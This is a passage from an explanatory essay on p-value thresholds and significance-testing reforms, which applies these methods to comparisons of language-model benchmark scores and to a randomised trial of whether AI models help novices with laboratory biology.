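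*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, April 2026) reports a much larger project, which repeated tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The project was part of SCORE, a programme that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). The typical replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original estimate, yet only 55% of the claims gave a significant result in the original direction. Many of the original effects must therefore have been absent or smaller than reported.

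That 55% combines original results just below 0.05 with much stronger ones, so we can't tell from it how many failures a threshold of 0.005 would have prevented. The figure also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures, and their estimates of the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

### Justify alpha case by case

Lakens and colleagues object to any universal threshold, including 0.05. They want researchers to choose α before collecting data, explain the choice and let their peers judge it, ideally at a journal that reviews the plan in advance. They would keep the test but drop the label "statistically significant".

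The best α depends on the harm done by each kind of error, the prior odds and the difficulty of getting data. Suppose the drug in the ten-patient trial is equally likely to do nothing or to raise blood pressure by 10 mmHg. If a false claim and a missed effect are equally harmful, the rule with the lowest expected harm is to declare an effect when the average rise exceeds 5 mmHg, which gives a one-sided α of 0.057. If a false claim is ten times as harmful, the cut-off rises to 7.3 mmHg and α falls to 0.010. With 40 patients and equally harmful errors, α is 0.0008, because a trial that large can detect nearly every real effect even with a strict threshold.

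A single default threshold ignores such differences. Someone studying a rare genetic condition may be unable to recruit 70% more patients, and a lower threshold could push researchers towards students and online volunteers, who are cheap to recruit. Larger original studies might also use up money that would otherwise pay for replications. In animal research, a larger sample raises ethical concerns. Lakens and colleagues add that the genetics precedent is misleading, because geneticists use their very low threshold to keep the overall false positive rate at 5% across very many tests.

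*Redefine or Justify?* rejects these arguments. Its abstract concludes that psychology is unlikely to give up significance testing soon, so lowering α is the best available remedy. A default is easier to enforce than an α justified for each study. Researchers rarely know the prior odds or the costs well enough to calculate α as in the drug example, and those who want a lenient threshold can usually find reasons for one. Fixing α in advance prevents them from choosing it to suit the result, but reviewers still have to judge whether the reasons are good.

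### Abandon thresholds

McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, think the 0.005 proposal leaves the main problem in place. A result usually has to pass p < 0.05 before anyone considers other factors, such as earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the design and data, and real-world costs and benefits. They would report p as a continuous number and give it no priority over the other factors.

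They also doubt that p deserves much weight even as a continuous measure. In the social and biomedical sciences, they argue, effects are small and variable but almost never exactly zero, and measurements always contain some systematic error. The usual null hypothesis assumes that both the effect and the systematic error are zero. Scientists therefore learn little from rejecting it, and the rejection doesn't establish the theory they prefer.

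Selecting results by a threshold also exaggerates published effects. If the drug's true effect is 5 mmHg, the ten-patient trials that reach p < 0.05 show an average rise of 8.3 mmHg. Those that reach p < 0.005 show an average rise of 10.4 mmHg, more than twice the true effect. A stricter threshold therefore makes the exaggeration worse unless studies also become larger.

McShane and colleagues find a further inconsistency in having one rule for discoveries and another for replications. Suppose two independent studies of an effect give p = 0.003 and p = 0.03. If the study with p = 0.003 came first, it is a discovery and the other study confirms it. If the study with p = 0.03 came first, it is only suggestive, although the two studies together provide the same evidence in either order.

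Instead of using a threshold, editors could ask reviewers to rate each consideration and could publish how they weight the ratings. A journal might then accept a paper with p = 0.2 if the question mattered and the authors described the uncertainty accurately. Outside publishing, decision makers would compare costs and benefits directly. A firm deciding which customers should get an expensive offer needs to know which ones will yield a profit, and a p-value doesn't provide that.

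One objection is that editors would lose an objective standard. McShane and colleagues reply that the standard was never fully objective, since different reasonable analyses of the same data give different p-values, and that editors already judge papers one at a time. Their scheme still gives editors more discretion, and an editor who favours a theory could rate its mechanism as plausible. McShane and colleagues offer no general template because they fear researchers would follow it as mechanically as they now follow the 0.05 threshold.

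### Keep thresholds, but set them in advance

In *P-value thresholds*, Mayo (2019), who also coauthored the paper by Lakens and colleagues, defends setting a threshold before each test. She distinguishes this from using the same threshold for every test. She also wants researchers to report the p-value they obtained and the effect sizes that the data do and don't support.

Her central argument is that no result can falsify a claim if researchers may not say in advance which results would count against it. A claim has passed a test only if some possible results would have counted against it. She applies the same argument to replication in her *Comments on “The ASA p-value statement 10 years on”*, where she asks why anyone should require replication if nobody can ever say that an effect has failed to replicate.

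Suppose a trial's main comparison gives p = 0.09, and the investigators then search through subgroups of patients until they find one with p = 0.03. If a threshold for the main comparison was fixed in advance, a critic can point out that the trial missed it. Mayo, in *Rejecting Statistical Significance Tests*, argues that such investigators are harder to hold to account without thresholds. John Ioannidis, whom Mayo quotes, similarly warned that without thresholds investigators could present any result as an important signal.

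Someone who rejects thresholds could answer that p = 0.09 is weak evidence and that readers can see this. Mayo replies that anyone who dismisses a result because its p-value is too large is using a threshold without admitting it. This is true of a reader who refuses to count the result as evidence at all, but a reader can also treat 0.09 as weaker evidence than 0.03, and be less confident, without drawing a line. Much of the protection against the subgroup search comes from publishing the analysis plan in advance, which McShane and colleagues could accept without accepting a cut-off. The threshold adds a public commitment about what will count as failure, which is most valuable when the investigators have a strong interest in success.

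Drug approval is her best example. If it followed the 2019 editorial's advice, the US Food and Drug Administration would have to stop comparing the p-values of late-stage trials with significance thresholds. Gelman replies that an approval threshold should depend on costs and benefits, not on a p-value. Even among those who signed the appeal in *Nature*, more than half of those who replied to a survey by Tom Hardwicke and Ioannidis did not want to exclude significance from all of science.

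### What journals have tried

The psychology journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* went further than any of these proposals and banned significance testing in 2015. Its editors had called the method invalid in a 2014 editorial, as Nuzzo (2020) recalls in *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance & P-Values*. Ronald Fricker and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology After Their p-Value Ban*, examined the 31 articles the journal published in 2016. In several, they found claims stronger than the data would have supported under a significance test, and readers usually lacked the information to notice.

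A critic of thresholds could object that Fricker and colleagues judged the articles by the standard in dispute. Their finding that the articles omitted information is more serious, but it is a stronger objection to the ban, which also covered confidence intervals, than to McShane and colleagues, who want authors to report p-values and intervals.

The leading medical journals have kept significance and put more conditions on its use. Carlin quotes their current instructions to authors:

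| Journal | What it asks of authors |
|---|---|
| *JAMA* | Give the size of the difference and its uncertainty before the p-value; state any significance level chosen in advance; do not write "trend toward significance" |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | Give estimates with every significance test; plan how to control the overall Type I error rate; without such a plan, give only estimates and unadjusted intervals for secondary outcomes |
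| *BMJ* | Do not call a non-significant study "negative"; describe the increases and decreases that are compatible with the results |

The *New England Journal* revised its rules in 2019, partly in response to the ASA, and restricted claims of an effect to analyses with a preset method for controlling Type I error. Mayo welcomed this as a stricter use of thresholds. Carlin thinks the journal is creating a problem for itself, because it prints intervals for secondary outcomes while forbidding readers to use them as tests.

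He also describes a 2020 case at *JAMA* in which the authors reported a risk ratio of 1.05 with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.10, and an editor asked for a p-value to three decimal places. The published version gave an interval from 0.999 to 1.098 and p = 0.054, and stated, at the editor's insistence, that the result "did not meet statistical significance". The extra decimals determined how the result was labelled but did not change the likely size of the risk.

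### Ten years after the ASA statement

Robert Matthews, whose account of p-values Mayo criticised, reviewed the decade since the 2016 statement in March 2026 and found only gradual change. Wasserstein told him that the statement had more than 8,000 citations, had influenced entire disciplines, and had made journal editors more careful because authors and reviewers brought it to their attention. David Spiegelhalter said in 2017, the year he became president of the Royal Statistical Society, that p-values were "just too familiar and useful" to eliminate. He has not changed his mind, and doubts that the issue is very important.

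Matthews reports that the 0.005 threshold is by far the most widely cited of the recent proposals. Benjamin told him that many researchers now understand its basic message, that standards of evidence for new discoveries are too low. Benjamin and his colleagues use 0.005 as their default, and he says there is now good evidence that findings with p-values below it replicate substantially more often. Critics of the proposal cite it too, so citations are a poor measure of how many researchers have adopted it.

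Matthews thought the 2021 task force had missed the point for those who see misuse as the main problem. Mayo answered that defending a tool is directly relevant when the ASA's executive director has called for abandoning it.

Carlin, speaking to clinical trialists in August 2026, wanted much more change. He would remove "statistical significance" from the vocabulary and have researchers begin by defining the quantity they want to estimate, such as the average benefit of a treatment in a stated population. He rejected the argument that trials are a special case. A single trial rarely leads directly to a decision, he said, and decisions rarely depend on one p-value alone.

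The figures he presented show little movement away from p-values. One survey of medical abstracts found that 29% reported confidence intervals in 2021, up from 0.5% in 1975, but 77% of those from 2015 to 2021 still used the language of significance. Another found p-values in 53% of full-text biomedical articles in 2025, up from 5% in 1990. Since 1998, between 94% and 98% of the articles with p-values have included at least one at or below 0.05. The reporting of exact p-values in abstracts, which most reformers want, rose from 18% in 1990 to 51% in 2015, the year before the ASA's statement, and was 50% in 2025.

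## Claims that one machine-learning model beats another

Biomedical papers often report p-values, but papers that compare machine-learning models usually print two scores and put the higher one in bold. The scores come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and are often the percentage the model gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of them used a statistical test or any estimate of uncertainty to compare results.

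NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has asked authors about error bars since 2021, in a checklist attached to each paper. Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least their main claims, according to the guidelines reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). They may answer "no" if they give a reason, and *paper information checklist* lists the cost of computing as an acceptable reason.

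The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks the checklist asks for too much. In *standard error of what now* (2025), he complains that one line about error bars has grown into a paragraph on standard deviations and normality, and that nobody has shown that these rules improve papers. If a test has only 15 hard mathematics problems, he would rather look at the answers. That is good advice when solving even one problem would be remarkable, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models that each get about 82% of ten thousand easier questions right.

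### What varies from one repetition to the next?

A p-value describes what would happen over repetitions, so a researcher has to decide what a repetition would change. It could mean testing the same models on new questions of the same kind, or running them again on the same questions, since language models usually generate text partly at random. It could also mean retraining both models from different random starting points.

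The February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been included. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be chosen.

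If the questions are fixed and each model always gives the same answers, nothing varies, so the gap between the models is a known number that needs no test, as Kotawala (2026) notes in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates fixed questions with a driving-theory test whose questions are all published in advance. But most readers of benchmark scores want to know how a model will do on other questions, so they need generalized accuracy.

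The usual calculation for generalized accuracy treats the questions as a random sample from a large population. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks chose even some of their questions at random, and 7.0% chose all of them that way. The population is therefore mostly imaginary, much like the repeated experiments that Fisher accused Neyman's followers of inventing. A p-value from such a benchmark shows how far chance in selecting the questions could explain a gap if they were a random sample, but not whether real users ask similar questions.

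### Two models on HellaSwag

HellaSwag is a benchmark of 10,042 multiple-choice questions in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description of an everyday scene. Google's gemma-7b gets 82.47% of them right and Meta's Llama-3-8B gets 82.02%, a gap of 46 questions, or 0.46 percentage points. Kotawala reports how often each model was right when the other was wrong. Combined with the two accuracies, this determines how many questions both models got right and how many both got wrong.

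| | Llama-3-8B right | Llama-3-8B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b right | 7,987 | 295 |
| gemma-7b wrong | 249 | 1,511 |

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 544 discordant items, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The other 9,498 questions favour neither model. If the two models are equally accurate over the whole population of questions, a discordant item is as likely to go to one model as to the other. The null hypothesis is therefore that gemma's 295 wins are like 295 heads in 544 tosses of a fair coin. The approximate version of the test gives

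z = (295 − 249) / √(295 + 249) = 46 / 23.3 = 1.97, so p = 0.049.

The exact version adds up the probabilities of 295 or more heads and doubles the total, which gives p = 0.054. The first version gives a different value because it approximates the probabilities of whole numbers of heads with a smooth normal curve. A researcher who looks only at the 0.05 threshold would announce a winner with the first version but not with the exact one. Neyman would tell the researcher to choose the version beforehand, while a Fisherian would see almost the same evidence in both.

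Papers often leave out the number of discordant items, but a reader can recover it from the gap and the approximate p-value. Here the gap is 46 questions and z is 1.97, so the number is about (46/1.97)² = 545.

A reader who knows only the two accuracies has to treat them as coming from separate sets of questions. The standard error of the gap is then 0.54 points instead of 0.23, and the p-value is 0.40. Pairing helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends reporting paired differences. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired test typically needs about 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

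### A Bayes factor from the same counts

To compute a Bayes factor, we need a prior for gemma's share of the discordant items, in case the models do differ. A simple choice is a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Every number of wins from 0 to 544 then has the same probability, 1/545. A fair coin gives exactly 295 heads with probability 0.0049, so

BF01 = 0.0049 × 545 = 2.7.

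The data favour the null hypothesis of no difference by 2.7 to 1, although the approximate test rejects it at the 5% level. With even prior odds, the null has a posterior probability of 0.73. This is a mild case of Lindley's paradox, because the uniform prior gives most of its probability to shares far from 50%, such as 20% or 90%.

Results for other models suggest a more realistic prior. MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, and Kotawala gives the discordant counts for nine pairs of adjacent models in its top ten. The higher-ranked model's share of the discordant questions ranges from 50.2% to 78.9%, and the root-mean-square distance from 50% is 13.5 percentage points. The second row of the next table uses a normal prior of that width.

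| Prior on gemma's share of the discordant items | BF01 |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0% to 100% | 2.7 |
| Normal around 50%, standard deviation 13.5 points | 0.96 |
| Normal around 50%, standard deviation 5 points | 0.49 |
| All on the observed share, 54.2% | 0.14 |

With the prior based on other models, the data hardly favour either hypothesis. Someone who expected close rivals to split their disagreements almost evenly would get odds of 2 to 1 for a difference, and no prior could give more than 7 to 1. The p-value of 0.049 is therefore at most weak evidence against exact equality under every prior in the table. The odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of equality depend on an unusually wide prior.

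### Could two different models be equally accurate?

All four Bayes factors assume that the two models could be exactly equal in accuracy. Gemma and Llama come from different companies, and on 544 questions one was right and the other wrong, so their accuracies over a large population of questions are very unlikely to be exactly equal. If exact equality is not a real possibility, only the direction and size of the gap are in doubt.

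With the same uniform prior, but no extra probability on 50%, the probability that gemma is the more accurate model is 0.976, which is close to one minus the one-sided p-value. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.0 to 0.9 points, and with a flat prior the probability that gemma leads by more than one point is about 1%. Gemma is probably better at this kind of question, but by so little that most users would choose between the models on price or speed.

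Putting prior probability on "no difference" makes more sense when a developer changes one detail of a model and the change may do almost nothing. Two of the MMLU-Pro models, CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, have only 52 discordant items out of 12,032. Near-equality is realistic for that pair, and a researcher who reported every small gain between such models would often be reporting noise.

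### How many questions a gap needs

The number of questions needed for 80% power at the 5% level is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of discordant items) / (gap)².

On HellaSwag, 5.4% of the questions are discordant. By the formula, reliably detecting a true gap of 0.46 points would take about 20,000 questions, twice as many as the benchmark has. A gap of one point would take about 4,200. With 300 questions and the same discordant share, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would be 3.8 points.

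Kotawala calls a gap "resolved" if the benchmark has at least as many questions as this formula requires for a gap of that size. By that standard, 11 of the 40 leaderboard comparisons and four of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs are unresolved. All seven leaderboard gaps of two points or less are unresolved, and all 23 above five points are resolved.

The standard is stricter than significance at 0.05. A gap is resolved only if z is at least 2.80, which corresponds to p = 0.005, the threshold Benjamin and his colleagues proposed for new discoveries. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro gaps has a p-value of 0.007. As Kotawala acknowledges, the calculation for a single pair adds no information to the p-value. It is more useful before a benchmark exists, when its designers can choose the gap they want to detect and write enough questions to detect it.

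### Noise from answers and from training

Chatbots often give different answers when someone asks the same question twice. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's answers. If a model answers each question K times and the researcher averages the results, only the second part shrinks:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance of answers / K) / number of questions.

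If the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance among answers to the same question is 1/6. Averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against trying to remove this noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. In the same example, the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no lower than before, and collecting more answers to the same questions can't reduce it.

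Wang measured the noise from models' answers and from the choice of questions on many benchmarks. He found that in paired comparisons, which compare the models question by question, the answers usually contribute more noise, so averaging over several answers to each question is very effective. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that each solve about half the problems needs a gap of 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

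Wang also suggests that readers who have only one model's accuracy use that model's standard error as the standard error of the paired gap. For gemma on HellaSwag this gives 0.38 points, well above the correct 0.23. The shortcut works best when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Answers on HellaSwag usually don't vary this way, because they are scored from the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed endings.

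Some developers report only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, for basing its confidence intervals on that variation. In NIST's terms, such an interval can be right for benchmark accuracy but is too narrow for generalized accuracy.

A significant gap between two finished models also doesn't show that one training method is better than the other. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in the random seed used for training. On one benchmark of factual questions, these pairs produced more significant differences than the null hypothesis predicts, while on HellaSwag they produced fewer. To claim that a new method works, a researcher has to train several models with each method, which is often too expensive for large language models.

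Earlier researchers could retrain their models with little computation, and much of the older literature compares training methods. In 1998 Thomas Dietterich showed that a popular t-test on repeated random splits of one data set rejects true null hypotheses far too often, and he recommended McNemar's test when an algorithm can be trained only once. In 2006 Janez Demšar recommended rank tests for comparisons across many data sets. In 2017 he, Alessio Benavoli and others argued that the field should replace such tests with Bayesian estimates of the probability that one method is better by a margin that matters.

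### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all its questions wrong, so the answers are not independent. If m questions share each group and their scores have a correlation r within groups, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × r.

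Miller computed standard errors with and without this correction for Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.9 times the uncorrected one, so the 2,500 answers gave as much information as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

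The correction can change whether a benchmark supports a ranking, even when the gap looks wide. The fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro are 6.6 points apart, a gap that 433 questions would be enough to detect if the questions were independent. But most of the gap comes from particular subjects. When Kotawala treats each of the 14 subjects as a group, the required number rises to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Of the nine pairs of models, the number left unresolved rises from four to six.

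That correction is right for someone who wants to know which model would do better in subjects outside the benchmark, but unnecessary for someone interested only in these 14 subjects, which are then not a sample. The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how the questions are grouped. It is five when each subject is split in two, and all nine when the questions are put into four groups by difficulty. Grouping by difficulty is hard to justify, since nobody chose the questions by drawing whole levels of difficulty at random. The groups have to reflect how the questions were collected or which new questions the researcher has in mind.

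### Error bars for small benchmarks

Miller recommends the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to it for those with fewer than a few hundred. Small benchmarks are increasingly common because good questions that test the limits of a model's ability are expensive to write. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, and MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions.

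The problem is easiest to see when a model gets everything right, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the normal interval shrinks to a single point. The next table compares the normal interval with three alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy that an approximate test would not reject, where the test calculates the standard error from the accuracy being tested. Clopper and Pearson's exact interval uses binomial probabilities. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior on accuracy.

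| Correct answers | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% | 70% to 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |

Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals by simulation. They drew a true accuracy at random between 0 and 1, generated a benchmark result from it, and checked whether each interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with 3, 10 or 30. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size. The exact interval was wider than necessary.

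The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform prior that the interval assumes. Rouder's simulation of optional stopping had the same feature. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with true accuracies that were mostly high or mostly low, and found that the Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the normal one. The Wilson interval also performs well and uses no prior, so a frequentist can accept Bowyer and colleagues' criticism of the normal interval without adopting Bayesian methods.

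Their case for Bayesian methods is stronger when questions come in groups or two models answer the same few questions. In their simulations of these cases, none of the frequentist intervals they tried, including the one with Miller's correction for groups, had the right coverage for small samples. A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. But these simulations also generate data from the model the Bayesian analysis assumes, and a real benchmark may not follow that model.

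The dispute with Miller is narrower than the title of their paper suggests. With 80 correct answers out of 100, the intervals are all about 16 percentage points wide and differ by about one point at each end. The choice of formula matters most for very small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%. Elsewhere, ignoring groups or failing to pair the models can do much more damage.

A better interval can't make 15 questions as informative as 1,500. Recht would say that the difficulty of the questions makes up for how few there are. Wang agrees that nobody would ask for a larger sample if a model solved one important open problem. On ordinary benchmarks, however, a model's first success may be a surprise, but once two models can each solve some of the tasks, their scores can differ by luck, just as they can on easy questions. Wang suggests getting more information from each hard task than a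 mark of right or wrong, for instance by examining how the model solved it.

### Rankings of many models

A leaderboard of nine models allows 36 pairwise comparisons, so luck alone could easily make one of the gaps "significant". Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false rejection at 5% or less. It compares the smallest of the 36 p-values with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops rejecting at the first p-value above its threshold.

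*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied this correction to nine models in the report on Meta's Llama 3. Their scores on MMLU, an older benchmark with 14,042 questions, ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction: 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 1.3 between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B.

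The three gaps narrowly missed significance, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. A normal approximation from the published scores gives unadjusted values of about 0.029, 0.025 and 0.017, all below 0.05. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the individual answers were not public, and so describes three as an upper limit on the number of gaps that miss significance. If the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, near the low end of what Kotawala found on MMLU-Pro, a paired test would have found all three gaps significant even after correction. But that assumes the questions are independent, and correcting for groups of related questions could weaken the results again. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence that readers can conclude little from published averages than that three of the eight positions were due to luck.

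Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two models named in advance is making one comparison, so the other 35 are irrelevant. The correction is needed when someone searches the table for a surprising gap or claims that the whole ranking is right. In Kotawala's 40 leaderboard comparisons, correcting for all of them raises the number of unresolved gaps from 11 to 14.

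Public leaderboards have a further problem, because new models keep arriving and people check the results whenever they like. Kotawala therefore also tries an e-process that bets on a wide range of possible shares of the discordant items, which leaves five of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs unresolved instead of four. On HellaSwag, the payoff is almost the reciprocal of the Bayes factor of 2.7, so this bet would turn one dollar into about 37 cents, far short of the 20 dollars needed to reject.

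Some recent leaderboards use these methods. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 current models by how fast their correct programs run, and applies Holm's correction to all 78 pairs. It finds significant differences in speed for 42 pairs on 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode, and for 21 pairs on a second set of ten problems. Each problem appears in seven programming languages, and treating every combination of problem and language as independent would have raised the second count from 21 to 33.

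Rua and colleagues call a model a "tied leader" if no other model beats it significantly. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra is one on both sets of problems. So is gpt-5.4-mini on the smaller set, although it has only an estimated 31% chance of producing a faster program than another model. It solved just 24 of the 70 combinations of problem and language, which left too few comparisons to show that it was slower. They warn that a tie doesn't mean the two models are equally good.

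## What p-values support in trials and audits of AI systems

Benchmark comparisons measure models working alone, so to find out what a model does for its users, researchers run randomised trials like those used to test drugs. One of the largest tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory biology, because governments and AI companies worry that models could teach dangerous skills to untrained people.

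*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on a set of biology tasks. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The main outcome, registered in advance, was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the one-sided p-value was 0.759.

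That p-value comes from Fisher's exact test, which works like the tea-tasting experiment. If the models made no difference to anyone, the same nine people would have finished whichever group they were in. Random assignment would then put four or more of the nine in the model group 75.9% of the time. The p-value is above one half because the test is for a benefit and the small difference went the other way.

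### What each school may conclude

A Fisherian would suspend judgment. The p-value amounts to 0.4 bits of information against the hypothesis of no benefit, less than one coin toss provides. The interval shows that the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it.

A follower of Neyman would not announce a benefit, and would ask what the trial could have detected. Its planners expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. But far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed success rate without models, the power was about 36% if models double the odds of finishing and 73% if they triple them. With five finishers in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 to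 reach significance.

Severity and likelihood ratios use the observed result as well as the design. The calculations in the table treat the total of nine finishers as fixed, as Fisher's test does. Severity here is the probability that more than four of the nine would have been in the model group if models had multiplied the odds by the stated amount.

| Models multiply the odds of finishing by | Success rate with models, if 6.6% without | Likelihood ratio for no effect over this effect | Severity of "the effect is no larger than this" |
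|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.6% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 12.3% | 2.4 to 1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 17.4% | 6.1 to 1 | 0.95 |

The trial is therefore good evidence against a tripling of the odds, about the effect its planners had in mind. It is weak evidence against a doubling and provides almost no evidence about smaller benefits.

Jeffreys's approach requires a prior for the effect. If the ten possible splits of the nine finishers between the groups are equally probable under the alternative, each has probability 0.1. The observed split has probability 0.251 under the null, so the Bayes factor BF01 is 2.5, and even prior odds give the null a posterior probability of 0.71. This is mild support for no effect, and a prior concentrated on small benefits would weaken that support.

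### One task with two p-values

On one individual task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).

The two analyses provide similar evidence, 4.1 bits (p = 0.059) and 5.3 bits (p = 0.025), but only the second p-value is below 0.05. The planned analysis included everyone, and leaving out people who stopped coming weakens the protection that random assignment provides, because having a model might affect who stays. The trial also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple tests, on the grounds that each task involves a distinct skill. Holm's correction would require the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.0125, and both 0.059 and 0.025 are higher.

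People with models also finished this task about six days sooner (p = 0.02). Models may well have helped with it, but Hong and colleagues make the stronger claim in their discussion that access "did improve" performance on the task.

### Why the pooled estimate answers another question

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks together. The model estimates the effect on each task partly from the other tasks' data, and allows for differences in skill between participants. It gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

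The 1.42 is a prediction for new people attempting a new task of the same general kind. The same statistical model gives a separate estimate for finishing the whole core sequence, a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability of a benefit. The raw ratio for the sequence was 0.79, but the model group did better on four of the five tasks, and pooling the results raises the estimate. Whether that is reasonable depends on how alike the tasks are. The interval for the 1.42 happens to have the same upper limit, 2.62, as the frequentist interval for the main outcome, but the two intervals concern different quantities.

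The 85.5% also can't be compared with the p-value of 0.759 as if one analysis had found a benefit and the other had not, because the Bayesian analysis uses many more successes and gives no prior probability to an effect of exactly zero. Someone who thought models might make no difference would get a lower probability of benefit from the same data. Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the main result disappointed them, so a new trial would test it better than these data do.

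At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, more people completed the step in the model group than in the other group. If the steps were independent, this would be like getting 21 heads in 22 tosses of a fair coin, with a p-value of about 5 in a million. But the steps follow one another, so a group that gets more people past an early step will tend to stay ahead at later ones. The team's analysis treats each person's furthest step as one result, and gives probabilities of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

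### From "no significant difference" to "did not help"

The trial paper's abstract reports "no significant difference" in the main outcome. Its discussion makes the stronger claim that access to models "did not improve" completion, though it adds that low completion rates make the result less informative. By November, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) had put the stronger claim in the headline of their article, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The article, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, correctly reports that success rates did not differ significantly, then tries to explain why the models "failed to uplift" the participants.

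This is the common mistake of reading a non-significant result as no effect, and it leads people to try to explain an absence of effect that the trial did not establish. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is still partly useful, because it shows from transcripts and notebooks that the models often gave wrong advice on a planning step that requires no manual skill. Such mistakes would limit any benefit, whether the true effect was zero or small.

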